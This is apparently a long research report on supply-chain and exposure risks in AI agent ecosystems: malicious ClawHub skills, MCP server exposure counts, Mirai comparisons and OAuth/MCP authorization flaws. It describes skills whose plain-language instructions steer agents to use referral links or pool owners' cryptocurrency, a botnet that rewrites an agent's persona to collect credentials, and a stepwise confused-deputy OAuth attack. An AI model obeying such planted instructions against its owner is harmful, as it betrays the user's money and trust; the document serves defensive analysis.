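Agent skills had a much larger outbreak of supply-chain attacks than MCP servers did. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, lets users install skills from a public registry called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing there required only an account more than a week old and a SKILL.md file, which holds the skill's instructions. Once installed, a skill could run commands with all the user's permissions.

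At the start of February, Koi (2026) audited every skill on ClawHub and attributed nearly all the malicious ones to a campaign it named ClawHavoc. A typical skill was advertised as a tool for tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos, and listed a "prerequisite" to install first. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open.

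Others soon published their own counts. The antivirus company Bitdefender gave two, in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* and *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks*. Snyk (2026), which sells code scanning, and Lakera, which sells protection for AI systems, also published counts. Researchers testing new scanners later covered far more skills, in *MalSkills* (2026) and in a study by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *From Instructions to Exploits*.

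| Source | Published in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 7.8% |
| Bitdefender, first figure | February | Not stated | Not stated | About 17% |
| Bitdefender, second figure | February | Not stated | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 on two registries | 76 | 1.9% |
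| Lakera | Undated | 4,310 collected, 221 in depth | 44 | 1% or 20% |
| *MalSkills* | March | About 150,000 on seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | October | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |

Timing explains part of the difference. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but the registry nearly quadrupled in size, so their share fell. The later studies also came after ClawHub had begun removing malicious skills.

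Cloning probably matters more. Bitdefender traced the malicious skills it found to 14 accounts, one of which had uploaded 354 packages. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count of at least 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts, 677 of them from one account. With so few publishers, the share of malicious skills mainly reflects how fast their scripts uploaded packages. It is a poor measure of how many criminals were active or how many users they reached.

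Sources also define "malicious" differently. Snyk reports 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline, but Zhao and colleagues, summarising the same study, describe these as skills with at least one security issue. Only 76 had confirmed malicious contents. Lakera distinguishes malice from carelessness more clearly. Of the 221 skills it studied closely, 43.4% contained command injection patterns and 70.1% requested broader account access than they needed, mostly without any sign of bad intent.

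Lakera doesn't explain how it chose those 221 skills. The 44 it found malicious are 20% of that group and 1% of all the skills it collected. If it picked suspicious skills to study, neither figure is a rate for the registry. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) shows how much the choice of sample matters. Its sample of 6,309 listings leaves out the most popular skills, because they already receive scrutiny, and the unused ones, because "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody". That makes sense for estimating users' exposure, but it would miss most of a campaign that relied on hundreds of clones nobody had installed.

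Download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people the attackers reached. Lakera's 44 skills had at least 12,559 downloads, but the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their download counts to rank above legitimate skills.

### What registries check now

ClawHub responded to the first reports by adding two scanners, ClawScan and VirusTotal. VirusTotal uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to read the whole skill, including its instructions, and summarise what it does, regardless of its stated purpose (VirusTotal, 2026). On 1 June ClawHub also announced a partnership with NVIDIA to analyse and document every skill. Another registry, Skills.sh, uses scanners from three security companies.

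When MCP's official registry opened as a preview in September 2025, it verified that a publisher controlled the GitHub account or internet domain in a server's name, and left security scanning to npm, PyPI and others. Verification would make it harder to impersonate Postmark, but it would not stop a developer who seemed honest from later releasing malicious code. OX Security's test showed that many other directories checked very little.

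The scanners still miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed ones on three registries that claim to scan. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. Three of these were fairly ordinary failures. Two repeated the ClawHavoc prerequisite trick, which had already appeared in more than 300 skills. The third hid its command at the top of a file padded with 22 MB of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to read. Another company had publicly reported that skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

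Stricter scanning would create false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. It caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, but its reported precision of 80.2% implies that it flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 15,000 of the 66,157 skills on ClawHub while finding a little over 600 malicious ones. The researchers confirmed which skills were malicious by running them and reviewing them by hand, but a registry that accepts hundreds of uploads a day could hardly do that for every alarm.

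These dates allow a rough test of the two-to-four-year claim.

| Incident | Control | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| left-pad, March 2016 | npm limits the removal of packages | Days |
| eslint-scope, July 2018 | npm requires two-factor login for its top 100 packages, February 2022 | About 3½ years |
| event-stream, November 2018 | npm offers signed provenance, April 2023 | Almost 4½ years |
| ClawHavoc, February 2026 | ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal | Within weeks |

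The pairings are loose, since several attacks preceded each of the slower controls. But the pattern makes sense, because a registry's operator can change its own rules or add a scanner almost at once, while two-factor login and provenance required many thousands of publishers to change how they worked. The claim is therefore wrong about scanning on ClawHub. It is too early to judge the claim for compulsory signing or verified publishers among MCP servers, because the window of two to four years after postmark-mcp runs from September 2027 to September 2029.

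Box hoped that developers would adopt npm's remedies from the start, but so far this has not happened. ClawHub acted quickly, but only after it had distributed hundreds of malicious skills.

### Harm without malicious code

The other two skills that Unit 42 found contained no malware. One, money-radar, claimed to advise people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Its instructions told the agent to download a list of about 60 products before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in the list. The publisher earned commission and could change the list at any time, while the user saw what looked like impartial advice from their own assistant.

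The other, letssendit, told agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator would buy first at the lowest price, and outside buyers might mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

Neither skill contains anything a conventional scanner would match. Downloading a list and sending a payment are normal things for an agent to do, and the harm comes from plain-language instructions about when to do them and for whose benefit. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) similarly notes that classical code and malware scanners often can't detect prompt injections in skills.

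Harm can also come from text and code together. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose last step was a mandatory "backup". The instruction looks routine, and the script it runs uploads a file, as many legitimate scripts do. Only someone who reads both can see that the skill sends every edited presentation to a stranger's server. The researchers' scanner translates each instruction into a line of simple code for an operation such as reading a file or sending data to an address, then joins these lines to the skill's real code and traces the data through both.

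A language model that reads the whole skill, like VirusTotal's, can in principle detect such things. But it has to judge intent, and people may disagree about the intent of a skill like money-radar. npm has had a mild version of this problem for years. Zimmermann and colleagues mention packages that send usage data to third parties. The packages' documentation discloses this, but people using a larger program built on them will probably never read it.

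### Where ordinary package vetting is enough

Some security writers see little new here. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) says the postmark-mcp attacker used familiar methods "with a MCP twist", and that anyone who had installed the genuine server from GitHub would have been safe. Security Boulevard, much like Delimarsky, advises users to treat a new MCP server like any other third-party software. It also advises them to read the source and pin the version.

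Koi objects that MCP servers are not like regular packages, because an agent uses them hundreds of times without stopping to think. The objection isn't strong in the case Koi describes, because an ordinary program that sent its email through a tampered library would also have copied every message automatically, and a reviewer could have found the extra line in either case.

The best evidence for the counter-view comes from *MalSkillBench* (2026), which classified 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub and calls the range of attacks "strikingly narrow". Most came from a few large campaigns and were ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. The sample probably understates attacks that work through instructions alone, since those are harder to detect. It also includes attacks that a reviewer of ordinary packages might not think to look for. One skill, project-init, attached itself to the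 start of the agent's sessions, so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code even if the user never invoked the skill again.

The counter-view seems mostly right for a server that runs on the user's own machine, provided that the reviewer reads the tool descriptions as carefully as the code. Review offers much less protection against a remote server, whose code the user never receives, or against a skill like money-radar that downloads part of its content each time it runs.

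Vetting skills is also less efficient than vetting packages. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that checking the 1,500 npm packages with the most dependents would cut the number of unchecked packages in an average install tenfold, because most installs include the same few packages. Users mostly install skills directly, so checking a popular skill does little to protect someone who installs a different one.

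## Insecure Internet-of-Things devices

An attacker who uses a malicious package or skill needs someone to install it. To break into the cheap connected products known as the Internet of Things (IoT), such as network cameras, video recorders and home routers, an attacker only had to find a device online and log in. Owners of MCP servers and personal agents take a similar risk when they make them reachable from the internet. Several companies have counted exposed servers and agents, so this comparison can be checked against measurements.

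### Why the devices stayed insecure

Manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same username and password. Many also left on Telnet, an old service that lets anyone who logs in run commands on the device. Few owners changed the password. Updates were rare. As Bursztein points out in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, people expect to "set and forget" such devices, so they are unlikely to install updates by hand.

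Neither manufacturers nor buyers had much reason to improve device security. A shopper could compare the price and picture quality of two cameras but not their security. A hijacked camera usually kept recording, and the damage fell on whoever the hijacker used it to attack. The manufacturer would have paid for better security, but strangers would have got most of the benefit.

### How Mirai built its botnet

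Mirai, which appeared in 2016, was the first botnet of IoT devices to become a well-known threat. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) reconstructed its spread from its published source code, more than 1,000 malware samples, and scans that reached a block of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

A device infected with Mirai sent connection requests to random addresses on ports 23 and 2323, where Telnet usually runs. When another device answered, it tried ten username and password pairs drawn at random from a list of 62, which included passwords such as 123456 and 888888. If one worked, it sent the address and login to the attacker's server. A second program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a matching copy of Mirai, and the newly infected device started scanning too.

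If all 62 username and password pairs were equally likely to be tried, a device that accepted just one of them had about a 15% chance of being infected each time a bot attacked it. That was enough for Mirai to spread because bots attacked repeatedly. Scanning began on 1 August 2016, and within 20 hours Mirai had infected 64,500 devices. The botnet had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and about 600,000 at its brief peak in late November. Restarting a device removed the malware, but another bot could log in if the password stayed the same.

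The operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. On 21 September Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on the site. On 21 October it attacked Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and cut many people off from Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The researchers think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted the other sites unintentionally.

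Mirai's author had published the code on 30 September, and other criminals soon ran their own versions. One of them later admitted in court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to take its competitors offline, according to Bursztein, who co-wrote the study.

By late February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices, probably in large part because of companies that controlled many devices or connections. When a version of Mirai disrupted 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers in November 2016, the company could send out a fix through its automatic update system. The number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that it intervened too. Getting owners to fix their own devices would have been much harder, because nothing on an infected camera shows who owns it or how to contact them.

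### Laws on passwords and updates

Lawmakers put the duty on manufacturers, but it took them years.

| Law | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | Signed September 2018; in effect from 1 January 2020 | Reasonable security features, such as a password unique to each device or one the user must set before first use |
| UK product security regime | Act passed December 2022; in effect from 29 April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published period for security updates |
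| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force from 10 December 2024; reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, no known exploitable flaws at release, and security updates throughout a support period |

California's law took effect almost three and a half years after Mirai appeared, and the UK's took effect nearly eight years after. Both deal directly with the default passwords that Mirai exploited, but they do less about updates. The UK regime requires manufacturers to state how long they will provide updates but sets no minimum period.

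The Cyber Resilience Act is broader and covers software sold on its own as well as devices. As of December 2026, only its reporting duties apply to manufacturers. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, even if the product was already on the market before the duties began. The duties that would have done most against Mirai, including automatic security updates where feasible, take effect more than 11 years after Mirai first appeared.

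### Agents as the next exposed devices

Few writers have taken the comparison with IoT further than the joke about the missing "S". Zenity, the agent-security company that demonstrated the "apples" attack on Cursor, wrote about robot vacuums that had turned into a surveillance network. It warned of repeating "the same pattern we've seen in IoT, cloud, and SaaS" (software sold as an online service), in which adoption comes first and governance later.

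*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) describes a February 2026 breach involving about 7,000 DJI vacuums. The paper examines agents that run on IoT hardware itself. These agents receive their messages through MQTT, the system that already coordinates many smart-home devices, so they inherit its weaknesses directly.

Other writers' predictions match later stages in the history of IoT, which went from mass exposure and automated scanning to botnets and then laws. In *MCP Servers on the Internet*, the internet-scanning company Censys suggests that exposed servers could join "some future botnet". Itamar Golan, founder of an AI-security company, told VentureBeat in early 2026 that standardised kits for attacking agents would emerge within a year. Dustycloud's *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* predicts an imminent worm. On the blog *Forgetting the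 past*, 0x4d44 had already forecast a major incident followed by regulation.

### Counting exposed MCP servers

In 2025, Knostic, which sells access controls for AI, made an early count of MCP servers on the internet. It used more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and sent each candidate the handshake that started MCP connections at the time. It confirmed 1,862 servers. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. That December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bitsight, a company that rates cyber risk, had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization.

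Censys found far more with a probe that also used the handshake and read each server's list of tools. It counted 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, and over 21,000 services by 6 May. It began scanning only on 24 April, so the increase probably reflects the scan's progress more than new servers. Because Censys and Knostic used different methods, their figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

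All these servers responded without a login, and about 90 advertised a tool with a name like `run_command`. But Censys never called a tool, and it notes that some may do nothing or require a further credential. One server, found on 18 hosts, offered what looked like a company's API keys, and Censys concluded that it was most likely bait for attackers. Other servers may be public on purpose. Sixty-nine were named "weather", and a public weather service, like a weather website, doesn't need a login.

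Censys also reports that 89.4% of the services used the March 2025 version of the protocol, which it calls the latest, although two newer versions had come out by then. The figure may reflect only the version Censys's probe proposed, rather than neglect, because under the old handshake a server that supported the client's proposed version had to answer with it.

Strangers already run automated scans for these servers. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server and found valid MCP handshakes from 49 addresses. The logs also contained requests for the files where AI coding assistants keep their settings and credentials.

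Logs from one host can't establish Santander Pelaez's conclusion that someone is scanning the whole internet, and some of the handshakes may have come from research scanners like those of Censys. The requests for credential files are harder to explain as research. The prediction of automated scanning, at least, has come true, less than 20 months after MCP's release.

### Counting exposed OpenClaw agents

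OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses the ClawHub skill registry, runs on its owner's machine and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, use a browser and run commands. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025 after building it in a few weeks with AI-written code and little testing.

Owners can manage an OpenClaw agent through a web page. In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for that page's title and found 21,639 instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz gives Bitsight's count in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers a count by the security-rating company SecurityScorecard. Hive Security, longform.social and Claw Times give later figures.

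| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Method | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Title of the control page | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | All instances seen in the period | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Icon of the control page | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, higher figure | February | Not stated | 135,000 |
| An independent researcher | Mid-February | Not stated | 42,665 |
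| Etay Maor of Cato Networks | March | Live search of Censys data | Almost 500,000 |
| Censys | 31 March | Fingerprint of the application | 63,070 |

These numbers don't form a trend. The article on longform.social calculates a fall of about 53% between February and the end of March, but it compares SecurityScorecard's 135,000 with Censys's 63,070. Maor searched Censys's data, yet his figure is about eight times Censys's own for the same month, possibly because his search matched much more than OpenClaw. Tens of thousands of instances were clearly reachable within about three months of the launch, so the prediction of mass exposure has also come true.

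An instance that anyone can reach is not necessarily open, however, just as anyone can load a webmail login page without being able to read the mail. Censys says that most of the instances it found required a token, a secret code, before a visitor could see or do anything. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of instances with a simple search. VentureBeat reports that eight of those he checked by hand were completely open, and Xakep says he checked several dozen. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it is consistent with Censys's observation.

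Xakep traces the open instances to a setting that trusted any connection from the same machine. Some owners had put OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them on. If they configured the proxy wrongly, every visitor appeared to be local and got in without a token. AutoGen Studio's unprotected local service also relied on the assumption that local connections could be trusted.

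It is less clear who was at fault. Censys says that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, while Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, says that it is open to the network by default. If Censys is right, most owners of exposed installations had changed something themselves, unlike the owners of cameras that shipped with Telnet switched on.

An agent can also be vulnerable without being reachable from the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page obtain the token from the user's browser and take control of the agent. Because the browser was on the same machine, the attack worked even on OpenClaw installations that accepted only local connections, which an internet scan would not count.

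### Whether anyone has hijacked them in bulk

SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine cites as evidence that attacks on exposed instances are "already occurring". This evidence is weak because most of the instances ran on rented cloud servers, where an address may have belonged to someone else at the time of the breach. SecurityScorecard also judged 12,812 instances open to remote takeover, but this doesn't mean that anyone had taken them over.

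Two confirmed attacks involved agents, but neither hijacked exposed ones. Dustycloud describes a supply-chain attack that compromised the package for Cline, a coding agent. The compromised package installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines, though the unwanted agents had apparently received no further instructions.

The other comes closer to the prediction. In August 2026 researchers at the security company ThreatDown found the files of a botnet they describe in ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026). It takes over machines whose owners have left the control port of Docker, the container software, open to the internet. It then installs Hermes Agent, an ordinary open-source agent, without changing its code. The attackers replace only the file that describes the agent's persona. Their 39-line version tells it to carry out tasks sent through the messaging app Telegram, stay on the machine and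 collect credentials. (ThreatDown found all this because the attackers had left their own storage open to the internet.)

CARBONATO is a botnet made of agents, but its victims were Docker users rather than people who had exposed an agent. As of December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of criminals taking over thousands of exposed MCP servers or OpenClaw instances. It could have happened unnoticed, since someone copying the keys from an open agent and leaving would be much harder to detect than Mirai's record-breaking floods of traffic.

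### What a hijacker gets, and who pays

Mirai needed a huge number of devices because each one was of little use to an attacker. Most of its bots scanned at under 250 bytes a second. A single open agent can be valuable. O'Reilly found Anthropic API keys, Slack credentials and months of private conversations, and Trend Micro reports that people also trust OpenClaw with financial decisions. Criminals therefore have less need to build a botnet, so the absence of one is weak evidence that agents are safe.

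An agent can also decide what is worth stealing. A Mirai bot could do only what its programmers had written, while CARBONATO's operators can describe a task in ordinary language. O'Reilly told Krebs on Security (2026) that someone who controls the agent can also hide messages or change its replies before the owner sees them. TechRadar's *AI agents like OpenClaw could do more harm than good* adds that a hijacked agent may transfer money without raising an alarm, because making transfers is part of its job.

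The differences between AI agents and Internet-of-Things devices make each hijacking worse, but they also give owners a better reason to prevent it. The owner of an infected camera lost almost nothing, while the owner of a hijacked agent may lose private messages, money and access to accounts. This weakens the economic argument that insecurity will persist without a law, but the argument still partly holds because an agent with access to a company's Slack also exposes colleagues who never chose to use it.

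Agent software is easier to repair than a camera. OpenClaw's developers released a fix for the browser flaw on 29 January 2026, several days before the flaw was publicly disclosed, but owners still had to install it. Heal Security reports that 78% of the exposed instances in SecurityScorecard's February data were running older versions. Those data were collected at most a few weeks after the fix, so they show a delay rather than the permanent neglect common among IoT devices. Claw Times notes that nobody can centrally update or switch off every copy of OpenClaw, the way Deutsche Telekom could with its routers.

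### Whether product-security law covers agents

California's SB-327 and the UK regime apply to physical products. SB-327 imposes no duty on manufacturers for unaffiliated software that users add to a device, and the UK regime exempts most laptops and desktop computers. Neither protects someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop. Both would normally cover a smart speaker sold with an agent built in, but a rule about default passwords does not prevent prompt injection.

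The Cyber Resilience Act covers software supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity. That should include a desktop agent that a company sells and any local MCP servers it ships. From December 2027, the company will have to set secure defaults and provide security updates. These duties would address an agent that accepts connections from anywhere by default.

Free software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and they don't face fines. This could matter for OpenClaw, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the project would move to a foundation. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. The lighter duties may also apply to the Agentic AI Foundation for MCP's development kits.

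It is less clear whether the Act covers a remote MCP server. The Act covers an online service that a product needs in order to work, if the product's manufacturer is responsible for that service, but it generally doesn't cover standalone services. Many of the servers that Censys found may be personal experiments, and almost half had a set of tools found on no other server. Even when the Act covers a piece of software, the duties fall on the supplier and don't stop an owner from connecting the software to the internet without requiring a login.

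## OAuth app sprawl

Remote MCP servers that require a login usually handle it through OAuth, which grants access without sharing a password. People have used OAuth since the late 2000s to connect calendars, mailing lists and sales tools, and many have more connections than they remember. Security writers call this OAuth sprawl. Because remote MCP servers also use OAuth, they partly continue this problem rather than just resembling it.

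### How a grant works and why it lasts

Suppose a travel app needs to read a user's calendar. Its developer has already registered it with the calendar company and received a client ID, which identifies the app.

1. The app opens the user's browser at the calendar company's authorization server, the service that issues permissions. The request contains the client ID, the scopes (the kinds of access the app wants, such as reading events) and a return address.
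2. The user signs in on the company's own site and sees a consent screen with the app's name and the scopes.
3. If the user accepts, the server sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code. The app exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to each request for calendar data.
4. Access tokens often expire after about an hour. The app usually gets a refresh token too, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user.

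The refresh token can keep a grant active after the user no longer needs it. If someone uses the travel app once and then deletes it from their phone, the token can stay valid until someone revokes it or it expires under the calendar company's rules.

Aaron Parecki thinks sprawl is more a byproduct of convenience than a flaw in OAuth. He has worked on the OAuth standards for years and directs identity standards at Okta, which manages logins for businesses. In Security Point Break's *The OAuth Access was Approved. But the AI Agent Chaos was Not*, he says developers don't want to bother users repeatedly, so "we're going to ask them once, and we're just going to remember that thing". The two best-known abuses of OAuth mostly support his view.

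### The Google Docs worm and the Drift theft

On 3 May 2017, Gmail users began receiving emails in which someone they knew seemed to be sharing a document. The link led to a genuine Google page, where an app called "Google Docs" asked for permission to manage their email and contacts. An outside developer had registered the app under that name. When a user accepted, the app received a token and sent the same email to the user's contacts. Two-factor login didn't help, because the users had signed in properly.

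Google disabled the app within about an hour and said it had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could mean up to a million people. The programmer André DeMarre had described the trick, registering an app under a trusted name, on an IETF mailing list in 2011, a year before OAuth 2.0 was finalized.

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens that customers had given to Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites. Drift used the tokens to record sales leads in its customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers had got into the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June, and later reached the systems where Drift kept its tokens. They didn't need consent phishing, which is tricking a user into approving a malicious app, because customers had already approved Drift, a genuine one.

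For about ten days, the attackers copied data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The theft affected more than 700 organisations, including the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. All of them had legitimately approved the connection, according to The Hacker News. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

In both cases OAuth worked as specified. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The first version of OAuth made apps sign each request with a secret, but version 2.0 dropped this largely because developers found it difficult. Extensions can now tie a token to a key that the app holds, but the MCP specification still uses bearer tokens.

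### What the platforms changed

After the worm, Google reviewed apps more strictly before they could request users' data, warned users about apps it had not verified, and let companies choose which apps their staff could connect. From 2019, many apps that read Gmail also had to pass an outside security assessment, which could cost the developer $15,000 or more.

Some other platforms left the decision to users for longer. Okta's *Why attackers keep winning with consent phishing* (2025) describes callers who posed as technical support and persuaded employees to authorize an app named "Salesforce Data Loader". Salesforce then announced that from late September 2025 users could no longer authorize apps that their company had not installed. Microsoft also planned to stop letting users approve new apps by default. These changes make it harder to get a fake app approved, but they would not have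 prevented the Drift theft, because the customers had installed Drift on purpose.

Consent phishing also continued. The Hacker News reports that EvilTokens, a phishing service launched in February 2026, compromised more than 340 organisations that use Microsoft 365 within five weeks. Victims typed a short code into Microsoft's real login page and unknowingly gave the attacker a refresh token, which stayed valid even after they changed their passwords. (The article is a contribution that promotes Reco, a product for monitoring such grants.)

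Google and Salesforce could tighten their rules because each controlled the authorization server for its own accounts and could cancel any app's tokens. No single company has that control over MCP.

### MCP's authorization rules, revision by revision

Under OAuth, developers traditionally register an app with each platform in advance. That doesn't suit MCP, where a client may first encounter a server when a user pastes in its address.

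MCP's March 2025 revision, the first with authorization rules, recommended dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and return address to the authorization server and immediately gets a client ID. hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* points out that this skips any review. Google, by contrast, asks developers for a company name, a domain, contact details and links to their policies. Where dynamic registration is open to everyone, a phisher can register anonymously and quickly replace any client that the service blocks. The victim sees the service's real domain and login page, so even passkeys don't help. In effect, MCP removed the kind of check that Google strengthened after the 2017 worm.

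The June 2025 revision addressed tokens that reach the wrong server. A malicious MCP server could direct the client to a reputable storage company's authorization server. The user would see a familiar login page and agree, and the client would then give the token to the malicious server, which could use it to read the user's files. The revision required clients to use resource indicators "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens", according to Model Context Protocol. The client must state the address of the server it wants the token for, and an MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server. In the example, the storage company could refuse to issue the token or recognise that it was meant for another server. However, this protection depends on the authorization server, which may ignore the address that clients are required to send.

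The same revision separated MCP servers from the authorization servers that issue their tokens. Clients could previously fall back on fixed login addresses. According to Descope, which sells login software, the revision replaced these with a published document that names the authorization server to use.

In November 2025 MCP began to recommend client ID metadata documents (Parecki, 2025). With this method, the client ID is a web address where the developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document from there, and a service can then decide whether to trust the developer's domain. hi120ki calls this an incomplete defence, but a phisher now needs a domain, which services can block. A malicious client could also supply an address inside the authorization server's private network and make the server send a request there.

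The current revision, from July 2026, deprecates dynamic registration, but the project's policy doesn't allow its removal until July 2027 at the earliest. If a reply names the authorization server that sent it, clients must also check that name before redeeming the code in the reply. Otherwise a malicious authorization server could trick a client into sending it a code that an honest one had issued. The check matters more for MCP than for an ordinary app because one deployment may involve several clients, servers and authorization servers, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains.

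Authorization is still optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A Fudan University study from May 2026, summarised in Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28*, found 7,973 reachable remote servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools without any authentication. The researchers then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of these servers, which makes the decision to retire it look sensible. These were the servers the team could test, so they may not be typical.

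### A confused deputy in the middle

Many MCP servers are proxies that connect MCP clients to an existing online service. If the service doesn't support dynamic registration, the proxy registers with it once and uses the same client ID for everybody. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. With a proxy for a file-storage service, the attack would go as follows.

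1. A user connects their assistant through the proxy and approves the connection on the storage service's consent screen. The service leaves a cookie in the browser to remember that this user has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
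4. The user clicks it. The proxy passes the browser on to the storage service, which sees the usual client ID, finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The service returns a code to the proxy, and the proxy then sends a code of its own to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can read the user's files through the proxy.

The proxy is the confused deputy, since it uses its standing permission on behalf of the attacker. The storage service can't prevent this because it can't distinguish between the proxy's clients. MCP's guidance therefore requires the proxy to show its own consent page, with the client's name, the scopes and the return address, before it contacts the service. Replacing dynamic registration probably wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can publish a metadata document too.

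AuthZed, which sells authorization software, reports that Obsidian Security found a way to bypass consent on the MCP server of Square, a payment company, and demonstrated a related account takeover with the MCP server of Wix, a website builder.

### The flaw in mcp-remote

The login process could also give a malicious server control of the user's computer. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in mcp-remote. This program, downloaded more than 437,000 times, lets desktop applications that support only local MCP servers connect to remote ones.

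When a remote server requires a login, the client looks up the address of the login page and opens it in a browser. The mcp-remote client did not properly check that address. On Windows it opened the address through PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands, so an attacker could hide a command in the address and the computer would run it. The user only had to connect to the attacker's server.

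This was the same kind of mistake Equixly had found in MCP servers, but in a client. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. Under MCP's guidance, clients should now accept only web addresses for login pages and never open them through a command shell. The flaw is evidence of careless coding around OAuth and has little to do with sprawl.

### Keys, passwords and "Allow All"

Many agents don't use OAuth at all. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil et al., 2025), an Okta study, examined plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to other companies' security products. It found that 75% used an API key (a long-lived secret that an administrator copies in by hand), 20% used a username and password, and 5% supported OAuth. These percentages would fit a sample of as few as 20 plugins, so they are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

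Local MCP servers had similar problems. Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code kept their settings, which often included keys, in files that any user of the same computer could read by default. Under MCP's rules, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of following its OAuth procedure, so switching remote servers to OAuth would not remove these keys.

OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow access. Winterford and colleagues praise the remote MCP server of Atlassian, a business-software company, for accepting only OAuth and only AI applications that Atlassian had approved. But an agent using the server could do everything its user could, so an administrator could not let agents edit pages in Atlassian's wiki while stopping them from changing support tickets.

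MCP has since added a way for a client to start with few scopes and request more when a task needs them. But each new request is supposed to include the scopes the client asked for before, so that it doesn't lose access. An agent that handles varied tasks will therefore tend to accumulate permissions.

A single broad permission grant can let an attacker into a company. Box's *AI agents are creating a new supply chain crisis* describes a breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and maintains popular open-source software. An employee had given a third-party AI tool "Allow All" permissions, and an attacker used them to get into the company. Okta had predicted in 2025 that agents would make the problem of authorizing apps urgent.

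Tools that ask for this access are easy to build. Abhishek Agrawal, whose company Material Security sells protection against risky grants, demonstrated a plausible AI email assistant that copied years of a user's mail to an attacker. He told Security Point Break that he could build such an app "in five seconds with Claude".

### Ninety paths through ten apps

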